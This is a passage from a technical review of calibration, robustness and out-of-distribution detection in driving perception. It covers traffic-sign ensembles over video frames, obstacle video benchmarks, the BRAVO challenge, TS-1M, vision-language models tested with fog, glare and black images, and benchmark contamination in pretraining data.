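Voting uses the same network on every image, so a gap in what the network has learned affects the whole series. A deep ensemble can reduce this problem, but running five networks on every frame takes five times the computation. Meding, Bodin and colleagues (2023), in *You can have your ensemble and run it too*, run only one network on each frame. The first network processes frame 1, the second processes frame 2, and so on, starting again after the fifth. The system then averages the probabilities over all frames.

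Only one frame of each recording in the Zenseact dataset is labelled, so tracking software followed 30,000 randomly chosen labelled signs back through the ten preceding frames. Each series has 11 images and covers two thirds of a second. The networks were trained on single images of other signs, and the series were used only for testing. If the tracker drifts to a neighbouring sign, the series contains images with the wrong label.

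These are the averages over five training runs:

| Method | Network runs per series | Accuracy | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, one random frame | 1 | 94.85% | 0.21 |
| One network, average over frames | 11 | 97.34% | 2.88 |
| Spread ensemble of five | 11 | 97.60% | 2.25 |
| Full ensemble of five | 55 | 97.64% | 2.25 |
| One network with dropout, average over frames | 11 | 97.10% | 4.03 |

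Averaging over frames removed almost half of the single network's errors. Some of that gain comes from comparing against a random frame, since the last frame usually shows the sign larger. The spread ensemble removed a tenth of the remaining errors and came within 0.04 points of the full ensemble with a fifth of the computation. Meding and colleagues expect that a car would still have to keep at least two of its networks in memory at once.

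The benefit of the extra networks is clearer for rare signs. For classes with at most 500 training images, accuracy was 87.42% on one frame, 87.70% with one network averaged over the series and 89.53% with the spread ensemble. More frames reduce aleatoric uncertainty, such as noise in a single picture, but they cannot make up for a shortage of training images. Different networks make different mistakes on rare signs, so averaging their predictions helps. The test has only 625 series of rare signs, so the ensemble's lead over the single network averaged over the series is about 11 series.

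Meding and colleagues also tested signs outside the known classes, such as destination signs. They flagged a series as unknown if the entropy of its averaged prediction exceeded a threshold, which they fitted on half of the series and tested on the other half. The spread ensemble of five networks correctly sorted 91.9% of series into known and unknown, compared with 89.5% for one network averaged over the frames. Temperature scaling, which fits only one number, raised the single network's result to 91.6%. Some false alarms were ambiguous signs from known classes.

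Another test applied six effects, such as motion blur, to the images at increasing strength. All methods lost accuracy at similar rates. The ensembles stayed better calibrated than the single network, but temperature scaling again closed most of the gap, except under Gaussian noise.

### Why averaging hurt calibration

Combining frames made the answers more accurate but the confidence less trustworthy, because Meding and colleagues fitted the temperature on single frames and averaged afterwards.

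If three views of a stop sign give "stop" probabilities of 70%, 90% and 98%, the average is 86%. That average is too low if the system correctly identifies nearly every sign with three such views, even if each probability was right for its own image.

The published figures imply a minimum size for this effect. On single frames, accuracy was 94.85% and the ECE was 0.21, so the average confidence must have been between 94.6% and 95.1%. Averaging the frames cannot raise this confidence, because the averaged probability of the final answer is never higher than the average of the top probabilities in the separate frames. Accuracy rose to 97.34%, so it must exceed confidence by at least about 2.3 percentage points, which accounts for most of the ECE of 2.88.

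The ensembles did somewhat better, probably because Meding and colleagues fitted one temperature to the average of all five networks. That temperature corrects for the loss of confidence from averaging networks, but not the loss from averaging frames.

Groß and colleagues avoided the problem by calibrating after the vote, counting how often the voted answer was wrong under each set of conditions. Unreliability rose only slightly, from 0.00094 for single images to 0.00101 for series. They had 392 series set aside for calibration, whereas Meding and colleagues used all their series for testing. Meding and colleagues suggest a calibration step for sequences as future work. A simple remedy could be to set aside a few thousand of their 30,000 series and fit a second temperature on them.

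*EV9V* (2026) is a benchmark of heart-ultrasound videos in which models must recognize which of nine views of the heart a video shows. One model was underconfident. It was right in 93.99% of videos but gave its answers an average probability of only 89.9%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) must have been at least 4.1%. Fitting a temperature to its predictions for whole videos reduced the ECE to 2.64%. Two other models were overconfident and needed the opposite correction, so no fixed adjustment would suit all methods.

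Underconfidence is usually the safer fault. If two images each give "stop" a probability of 95% and "yield" 5%, multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives "stop" 99.7%, while averaging leaves it at 95%. Multiplication is correct if the images provide independent evidence, and averaging is correct if the second image adds nothing new. Real frames lie somewhere in between. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) describes the same choice for a robot that has to find an object from a verbal description. Multiplication counted nearly identical views as new evidence and became overconfident, so the system uses a moving average:

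new estimate = ω × old estimate + (1 − ω) × estimate from the latest image.

A larger ω gives the system a longer memory. This kind of average still needs to be calibrated on image series for the probability to match the error rate.

The Zenseact series would also suit a test of the timeseries-aware wrapper in real conditions, since the dataset records the weather and the position of the sun. It has 30,000 different signs, so a group without errors could support a much lower upper bound on the error rate. For an error-free group of 10,000 signs, the bound at 99.9% confidence would be 0.07%, compared with 1.7% if all 392 GTSRB calibration signs were in one error-free group.

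### Obstacles in video

A sequence can show whether a detector keeps track of an unknown obstacle or loses it from one frame to the next. Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) assembled four video tests in *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*. Three come from the earlier obstacle datasets Lost and Found, SOS and LidarSOD. The fourth consists of 12 long sequences, totalling 12,480 frames, from the Chinese driving dataset Apolloscape.

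Rai and colleagues started from an existing measure, video consistency. Among the pixels that belong to an obstacle in every frame of a short clip, it measures the share that the method also flags in every frame. A method that flags the whole image in every frame would score 100%, so they compute the same share for the background and take the harmonic mean of the two, which they call VC*. Such a method scores zero on VC*.

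Their most successful method, CC-SAM2, adapts SAM 2, a large pretrained model for segmenting images and video. The table compares it with the highest-logit score, which treats each frame separately:

| Dataset | Country | FPR95, highest logit | FPR95, CC-SAM2 | VC*, highest logit | VC*, CC-SAM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Germany | 36.1% | 6.2% | 52.1% | 54.2% |
| SOS | Germany | 21.0% | 3.7% | 60.2% | 43.3% |
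| LidarSOD | India | 26.1% | 25.6% | 37.5% | 40.5% |
| Apolloscape | China | – | 3.9% | – | 8.3% |

Rai and colleagues conclude that using information over time greatly reduces false alarms, but the evidence for this is weak. CC-SAM2 has the lowest FPR95 on all four datasets, but it benefits from pretraining on millions of object outlines, which most of the single-image methods lack. On consistency, where a video method should have its clearest advantage, the highest-logit score nearly matches CC-SAM2 on Lost and Found and beats it on SOS.

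In a separate experiment on SOS, CC-SAM2's average precision fell from 65.3% with two frames to 42.6% with four and 16.9% with eight. Rai and colleagues suspect that the frames are too far apart, since SOS has labels for only about three frames per second. At 50 km/h, a car travels more than four metres between labelled frames. A test with a single frame, or with the same pretrained model and no memory, would show more directly what the sequence contributes.

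They also removed obstacles under 225 pixels in Lost and Found and SOS, and under 100 pixels in LidarSOD. Distant obstacles are often that small, and they are the ones for which combining several weak views could produce a useful warning.

The long Apolloscape sequences are the hardest test. CC-SAM2 is the most consistent method there, but its average precision is only 2.1%. The obstacles include traffic cones, dustbins, tricycles and road poles. Cityscapes has a class for poles, so a network may lose points for correctly recognizing a pole, as it may for recognizing the children in Lost and Found.

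### Unknown objects with an identity

Mohan, Luz and colleagues (2026) made a much more varied test, *WayPOP*, by adding 3D models of unknown objects to real Waymo video. About 670 different models appear as 980 tracks in 21,300 images. Each object has a fixed place in the 3D scene, so the car's recorded movement determines where it appears in each image. The object keeps the same ID over time and across five cameras, and the team also adjusted the lidar data to include it.

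The benchmark has three levels of difficulty. A method must first outline known and unknown objects in separate images, then follow them through the front camera's video, and finally recognize them as they pass from one camera's view into another's. Mohan and colleagues score known and unknown objects separately and report that current methods have serious difficulty finding unknown objects and keeping their identities consistent.

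The 670 object models are a far larger sample than earlier tests used. If they were a random sample of the kinds of objects found on roads, a method that detected all of them would miss at most 0.45% of all kinds (with 95% confidence), compared with 9% for the 31 kinds in the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan. But the backgrounds come from only 20 recorded sequences, and a method may respond to traces of the rendering, just as methods have responded to traces of pasting.

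The inserted objects never move, so the benchmark has no running animals or rolling tyres. Other vehicles occasionally drive through an inserted object. Mohan and colleagues also placed smaller objects near the car and larger ones farther away. This keeps the objects visible but leaves out many of the small, distant obstacles for which a longer series of images would be most useful.

The scores evaluate the predicted outlines and identities of objects but not the probabilities a model states. To test calibration over time, researchers could group predictions by the number of frames an object has been visible for, then compare the stated risk with the error rate in each group. The object IDs in *WayPOP* make this possible. All frames of one object would have to stay in the same calibration or test set, and preferably so would all objects from one recorded sequence.

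## Large pretrained models on these tests, from 2024

The corruptions in ImageNet-C and many "unknown" objects are no longer new to models pretrained on web images. A cow counts as unknown in SegmentMeIfYouCan because Cityscapes has no class for cows. But by 2024, many of the best networks were pretrained on millions of web images, which almost certainly include cows.

If a large pretrained network has seen cows in pretraining, a cow is unknown only in that the network has no label for it. A high score on such objects gives little information about objects that are also absent from the pretraining data, and few users can check what those data contain.

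### The BRAVO challenge

Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, describe a competition that scored segmentation networks on several of these problems at once. It drew nearly 100 submissions in two tracks. In the first, teams could fine-tune only on Cityscapes. In the second, they could use up to seven driving datasets. The test images formed six subsets:

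| Subset | Source | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Real | Fog, night, rain and snow |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | Real | Unknown objects |
| Synrain | 500 altered Cityscapes images | Raindrops on the lens |
| Synobjs | 656 altered Cityscapes images | Artificial objects of 26 unknown classes |
| Synflare | 308 altered Cityscapes images | Light flares |
| Out-of-context | 329 altered Cityscapes images | Random backgrounds |

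The four altered subsets contain 1,793 images, but all of them come from the 500 Cityscapes validation scenes.

For each pixel, a network had to give a class and a confidence. The "semantic" score covers pixels that show a known class and are still readable. It combines six measures:

- the average IoU;
- the expected calibration error (ECE);
- four measures of how well the confidence separates correct pixels from wrong ones. These are the area under the ROC curve, FPR95, and average precision for finding correct pixels and for finding errors.

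The unknown-object score covers SegmentMeIfYouCan and Synobjs. It combines the area under the ROC curve, FPR95 and average precision, which measure how well the model's low confidence identifies unknown objects.

Each score is the harmonic mean of its measures, with ECE and FPR95 subtracted from 1 so that higher is always better. The final BRAVO index is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

index = 2 × semantic × unknown / (semantic + unknown).

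The winner scored 69.8 and 88.1, for an index of 2 × 69.8 × 88.1 / 157.9 = 77.9. An entry called PhyFea scored 66.3 and 22.5, for an index of 2 × 66.3 × 22.5 / 88.8 = 33.6; an ordinary average would have been 44.4. Although PhyFea's semantic score was only 3.5 points below the winner's, it finished behind an unmodified SegFormer network that scored 45.3 and 49.2, for an index of 47.1.

### How the winner won

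In *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*, Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024) took DINOv2, a network pretrained on unlabelled images, added a single linear layer that turns its features into class scores, and fine-tuned the whole network on Cityscapes.

Vu and colleagues list each team's best entry, which puts the winner 16.7 points ahead of the next entry, a version of PixOOD that scored 61.2. Kerssies and colleagues put their own lead at 10.1 points because they include another PixOOD entry, which scored 67.8. That entry's results match those of one PixOOD version on SegmentMeIfYouCan and Synobjs and those of another version on the other four subsets, so it seems to have switched networks between subsets. A car could do this only if it first identified the kind of problem it faced.

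Kerssies and colleagues also entered variants of their own network, which help to show where the lead came from:

| Network | Average IoU | ECE | Average precision for errors | Semantic score | Unknown-object score | BRAVO index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT III, small | 44.9 | 1.7 | 54.7 | 62.8 | 47.6 | 54.1 |
| DINOv2, small | 66.5 | 2.5 | 45.1 | 69.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 |
| DINOv2, large (winner) | 76.7 | 2.0 | 40.0 | 69.8 | 88.1 | 77.9 |
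| DINOv2, giant | 77.6 | 1.8 | 39.3 | 70.0 | 83.4 | 76.1 |
| DINOv2, giant, with Mask2Former | 78.2 | 5.0 | 23.2 | 49.7 | 92.1 | 64.5 |

DeiT III is the same type of network as the small DINOv2, but it was pretrained only on the standard ImageNet collection. Replacing it with DINOv2 raised the index by 15.8 points, more than any increase in size did. The two also differ in training method, so the amount of data may not explain the whole gain. DeiT III was slightly better calibrated but far less accurate.

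The most accurate network in the competition, shown in the last row, uses Mask2Former, a more elaborate decoder, in place of the linear layer. Its confidence was a poor guide to its errors on ordinary pixels. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct pixels, it also accepted 63.6% of the wrong ones, compared with 37.6% for the same network with a linear layer. However, its confidence worked better than any other for finding unknown objects.

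The semantic score also has a flaw. If confidence were random, the average precision for finding errors would equal the error rate, so a network that misclassifies 20% of pixels would score 20% and one that misclassifies 5% would score 5%. Accurate networks therefore tend to have lower average precision, and the harmonic mean gives the lowest values the most influence. The average IoU rose by 11.1 points from the small to the giant DINOv2, but the semantic score rose by only 0.9. Kerssies and colleagues also suspect that errors are harder to find in accurate networks because they are rarer.

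A three-network ensemble from McGill University shows again that ranking and calibration are separate. It was among the best at ranking correct pixels above wrong ones, with an area under the ROC curve of 92.5%, but its ECE was 52.7%. It classified most pixels correctly, so its confidence must have been far too low.

### What the two scores have in common

Across all submissions, the semantic and unknown-object scores were uncorrelated (R = −0.05), so a network's performance in bad weather did not predict how well it found unknown objects.

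Results on the subsets with ordinary classes, however, were largely consistent with one another. Results on real rain had a correlation of 0.92 with those on real fog, 0.97 with those on real snow, and 0.94 with those on flares and on random backgrounds, but only 0.80 with those on artificial raindrops. If the artificial raindrops reproduced something specific to rain, results on them should have been the best predictor of results on real rain. The subsets probably measure mainly how good a network is overall, which is also a problem for the correlations between artificial corruptions and ACDC.

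The winner's advantage also came mostly from unknown objects. It scored 89.9 on SegmentMeIfYouCan, compared with 74.9 for the best rival team. A rival entry scored higher than the winner on raindrops, flares and random backgrounds.

Vu and colleagues say the most surprising finding was that more training datasets did not help. The best entry in the second track reached only 62.6, but the winning team did not compete there, so comparing the best scores from the two tracks mixes the effect of the data with that of the network. Two teams entered both tracks, and extra driving data made little difference to their overall scores. PixOOD with the same decoder improved from 59.4 to 60.8 when its team added BDD100K images, gaining 6.2 points on the semantic score and losing 10.8 on unknown objects. The McGill ensemble fell from 61.1 to 58.8.

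### TS-1M: signs from many countries

The largest test of pretrained models on traffic signs is TS-1M, which Zhao and colleagues built by merging the older sign datasets with other public sources. They compared the pictures and meanings of signs across countries to define 454 classes. Signs with different numbers or directions stayed separate, so "speed limit 30" and "speed limit 40" are two classes.

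Zhao and colleagues started with about 975,000 images, slightly fewer than the million in the name, and added about 293,000 altered copies, for a total of 1,267,558. Of the copies, 40% have changes such as rotation or scaling, 40% have different brightness or colour, and 20% have blur or noise. The test set also contains copies, so its 233,611 images correspond to roughly 180,000 originals.

The split always keeps an original image and its copies together, in either the training set or the test set. The description includes no such rule for different frames of one physical sign. If the split did not keep these frames together, a GTSRB sign with 30 images would have five or six in the test set and the rest in the training set, which would make the main test too easy.

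Zhao and colleagues compared 19 models. Ten had learned from labelled ImageNet photographs. Five were self-supervised, meaning that they had learned from the same photographs without labels, for instance by filling in hidden patches. Four were vision-language models, which learn from images together with text. CLIP matches a picture with the best-fitting class name, while LLaVA writes the name as text. After fine-tuning on TS-1M, their accuracies included:

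| Model | Pretraining | All test images | Ten new datasets | Rare classes | Unclear images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labelled images | 92.6% | 89.0% | 83.8% | 87.7% |
| ConvNeXt | Labelled images | 94.3% | 91.4% | 87.8% | 90.9% |
| MAE | Unlabelled images | 91.6% | 87.6% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| SimMIM | Unlabelled images | 94.0% | 90.8% | 87.1% | 90.0% |
| CLIP | Images with text | 95.3% | 93.5% | 92.9% | 93.1% |
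| LLaVA | Images with text | 94.1% | 90.4% | 86.6% | 89.3% |

"Rare" means a class with fewer than 40 test images, though given the split ratio it can still have up to about 177 training images. "Unclear" means smaller than 30 × 30 pixels, so this set mainly represents distant signs, not rain or fog.

For the "new datasets" column, Zhao and colleagues trained each model ten times, each time leaving out one dataset and all other images from the same country, except that for the worldwide Mapillary dataset they left out only the dataset itself. CLIP did best on every dataset except GTSRB, where it got 94.3% right, slightly less than ResNet-50's 94.9%. No model exceeded 95.0% there, although all of them could presumably still learn from similar Belgian and Polish signs. The winner of the 2011 competition, which had trained on German signs, made about a ninth as many errors, but it chose among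 only 43 classes.

CLIP's lead is largest on rare classes, where text may help because the class name carries information. But CLIP also differed from the other models in its pretraining images and design, and Zhao and colleagues do not attribute the result to text alone. The self-supervised models varied as much as the supervised ones did. MAE and SimMIM both learn by filling in missing patches, but one did better than ResNet-50 and the other did worse.

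Text also introduces a new weakness. CLIP's accuracy was 95.5% when the text for each class was just its name. It fell to 67.4% when Zhao and colleagues added a description of the scene and the traffic rule without training on such descriptions. After training with the longer text, accuracy was 95.8%.

TS-1M contains single images and no tracks, and its tests measure accuracy but not calibration. They cannot show whether CLIP is less confident on the small, distant signs that it misclassifies.

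### Whether the answer depends on the picture

Newer driving systems use vision-language models to answer questions about a scene or explain a decision. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of these models with DriveBench, a set of 20,498 question-answer pairs based on nuScenes scenes. They used clean images, 15 types of corrupted image, and completely black images.

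Corruptions hardly affected most models. On questions about the car's own behaviour, people's scores fell from 69.5 on clean images to 54.1 on damaged ones, while GPT-4o's went from 45.4 to 44.3. In an ordinary corruption test, this would count as excellent robustness. The black images suggest another explanation. These are accuracies on questions about how a road user is moving, with three possible answers:

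| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.5% |

GPT-4o scored as well without a picture as with one, and far above the 33% expected from random guessing. The questions specify the camera and the object's position in the image, and a model can use these to guess which way a car is heading. In the original question set, "going straight" was also the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own movement, so Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers.

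A model that ignores the image will score the same with or without fog, so a corruption test means little unless the model is also tested on black images. The result does not apply to every model, since the larger Qwen2-VL clearly relied on the images. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests a test of about 200 questions and a margin of error of roughly seven points. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

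The wording of a question can also reveal its answer. Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*, fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions written by software. Given no images, the model scored 66.9% above random guessing. After they removed the clues from the text, its score was only 2.9% above random guessing.

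The problem persists in newer work. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tests six open models with and without images from BDD100K and nuScenes, and changes the weather in a scene to see whether the answer changes. The models reacted little to the weather changes and gave confident decisions even without an image. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces DriveAnswer, which pairs each question with a version that lacks the visual evidence for its answer. A reliable model should answer only the version with the evidence.

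### Confidence in fog and glare

Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, measured calibration directly. They added glare, fog, motion blur or blurred patches to the images for four sets of driving questions and tested five models with at most ten billion parameters. Glare did the most damage on a set of 1,117 questions about nuScenes scenes:

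| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, glare | ECE, clean | ECE, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 49.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 54.7% | 63.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 29.5% | 40.4% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 23.8% | 22.0% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% | 45.1% | 19.1% | 21.9% |

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE). On that assumption, Qwen3.5's average confidence was about 92% on clean images and 93% in glare, even though its accuracy was 12.6 points lower in glare.

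The Brier scores are just as poor. Qwen3.5 scored 0.475 on clean images, much worse than the 0.421 × 0.579 = 0.244 it would have scored by stating 42% confidence for every answer.

On a second set, taken from French driving-theory tests, damaging the images changed the models' accuracies by at most 2.2 points. With 1,000 questions, most of these changes are within the margin of error. Mammen and colleagues also used a separate uncertainty score to distinguish right from wrong answers on this set, but the areas under the ROC curve were all between 49% and 57%, where 50% is chance, so the score did not give useful warning of wrong answers.

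In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) tested how thick fog must be before a model's confidence drops. They added fog to 1,000 everyday photographs, using the same kind of distance formula as Foggy Cityscapes, and reduced visibility in steps from 250 metres to 1.95 metres. Five small models had to choose which of four options named the object in a red box.

Accuracy fell halfway to chance at a visibility of 12 to 16 metres. At 1.95 metres it was no better than guessing, yet four of the five models still had an average confidence between 68% and 84%. When these four were prompted to state their confidence in words, it averaged between 61% and 100%. Their confidence did not drop as far as accuracy until visibility was less than a sixth of the level at which accuracy collapsed, if it dropped that far at all.

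Only the ratio of distance to visibility matters in the formula, and half of the scenes had a typical depth of less than 13.8 metres, so the collapse occurs roughly when visibility equals the distance to the object. For a traffic sign 80 metres away, that would mean a visibility of about 70 to 90 metres, which drivers encounter. The figures in metres are approximate because the distances were estimated by software. Fauzan and Surya also matched the fog in ImageNet-C to their scale and found that its five strengths correspond only to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres. In their photographs, fog in this range lowered the models' accuracy by less than five points, so the usual fog test would have missed the collapse.

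Adding the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" worked fairly well. The models chose it at about the visibility where accuracy fell. When the option was a plain "I don't know", one model began choosing it only after its accuracy had fallen. Wording also mattered in DriveBench. When the question mentioned the damage to the image, some models replied that they could not determine the answer. The benchmark counted such replies as errors, although they may be the safest response.

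A model's internal probabilities can be informative even when its stated confidence is not. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) found that the internal probabilities of two small models separated right from wrong answers on degraded images with an area under the ROC curve of up to 0.99, while their stated confidence did no better than chance. This is compatible with the fog results, because confidence scores can rank answers correctly and still be far too high. Developers could recalibrate such a model if they have access to its internal probabilities.

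Larger models have had fewer such tests. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses camera, lidar and radar data from real fog, rain, sleet and snow. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right cautious action in 99.8% of cases but correctly judged how visible an object was to a given sensor in only 54.5%. GPT-5 scored 92.2% and 43.6%. A model that always recommends caution might do well on the first task without interpreting the scene. *ObsDriveBench* attributes the low scores on visibility to bad weather, but Gemini did slightly better in fog than in normal weather, and GPT-5 did best in sleet. Gemini also helped write the questions and labels, which may have favoured it, although people checked them afterwards.

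Answers to questions measure driving only indirectly. *Lost in Fog* (2026) instead tests the paths that the driving model Alpamayo R1 plans in 1,996 recorded situations under eight kinds of sensor damage. It also tests how consistent the model's stated reasoning is. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) includes a competition that tests driving models on damaged images and failing sensors.

### Test images in the pretraining data

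A model may do well on a public test because its pretraining data contained the test images. GTSRB has been public since 2011, so web crawls may have collected its images. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that every benchmark it examined shared images with large pretraining collections. Identical images usually made up less than 3% of a benchmark, and near-identical ones up to 7%.

Overlap on this scale has little effect on high scores. If 7% of the test images were in the pretraining data and the model got all of those right, a measured accuracy of 95.3% would mean an accuracy of (95.3 − 7) / 0.93 = 94.9% on the other images.

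Some datasets have much more overlap, though the measurement is uncertain. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, Xu (2026) searched a public collection of medical images for close matches to test images. One image-comparison network found matches for 19.8% of the images in the SLAKE-En benchmark, and another found matches for 4.2%. Xu treats the matches as a sign of a shared source, not as proof that the same image appears in both the collection and the benchmark.

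TS-1M excludes the target dataset only from fine-tuning, so the pretraining data may still overlap with it. The results for Polish signs give some reason to suspect this. CLIP got 97.2% right and LLaVA, which uses a CLIP image network, got 95.7%, while no other model exceeded 88.6%. The Polish images appeared online in 2020, the year before CLIP was published. If memorization alone explained CLIP's lead over ResNet-50, which got 84.6%, about 82% of the test images would have to be in the pretraining data. That is far more than the usual overlap, but it is possible if a web crawl collected the whole dataset.

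Before fine-tuning, CLIP classified only 6.6% of the TS-1M test images correctly, which suggests that it had not memorized their labels. It could still have learned useful features from the images without learning their classes.

The same question arises for the BRAVO winner, which is built on DINOv2. *DINOv2* (2023) describes collecting training images from the web that were similar to those in selected research datasets. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) describes the resulting collection as closely aligned with classic vision tests. DINOv2's developers removed near-copies of test images from the training data, but only for the benchmarks in their own paper, so images from other benchmarks may remain. SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly images came from the web, and the winner's lead was largest on that dataset. Finding these images in the training data would not prove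 that they caused the lead, because DINOv2 learns without labels.

*Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) tests for leaked questions by measuring a model's accuracy on altered versions of them. In experiments with models deliberately trained on test data, this method consistently detected the contamination, while earlier methods missed some cases or gave contradictory results. For traffic signs, a more direct check would be to photograph the same types of sign again after a model's pretraining has ended. Leakage is a likely cause if accuracy on the new pictures falls much more for the pretrained model than for a network trained from scratch.
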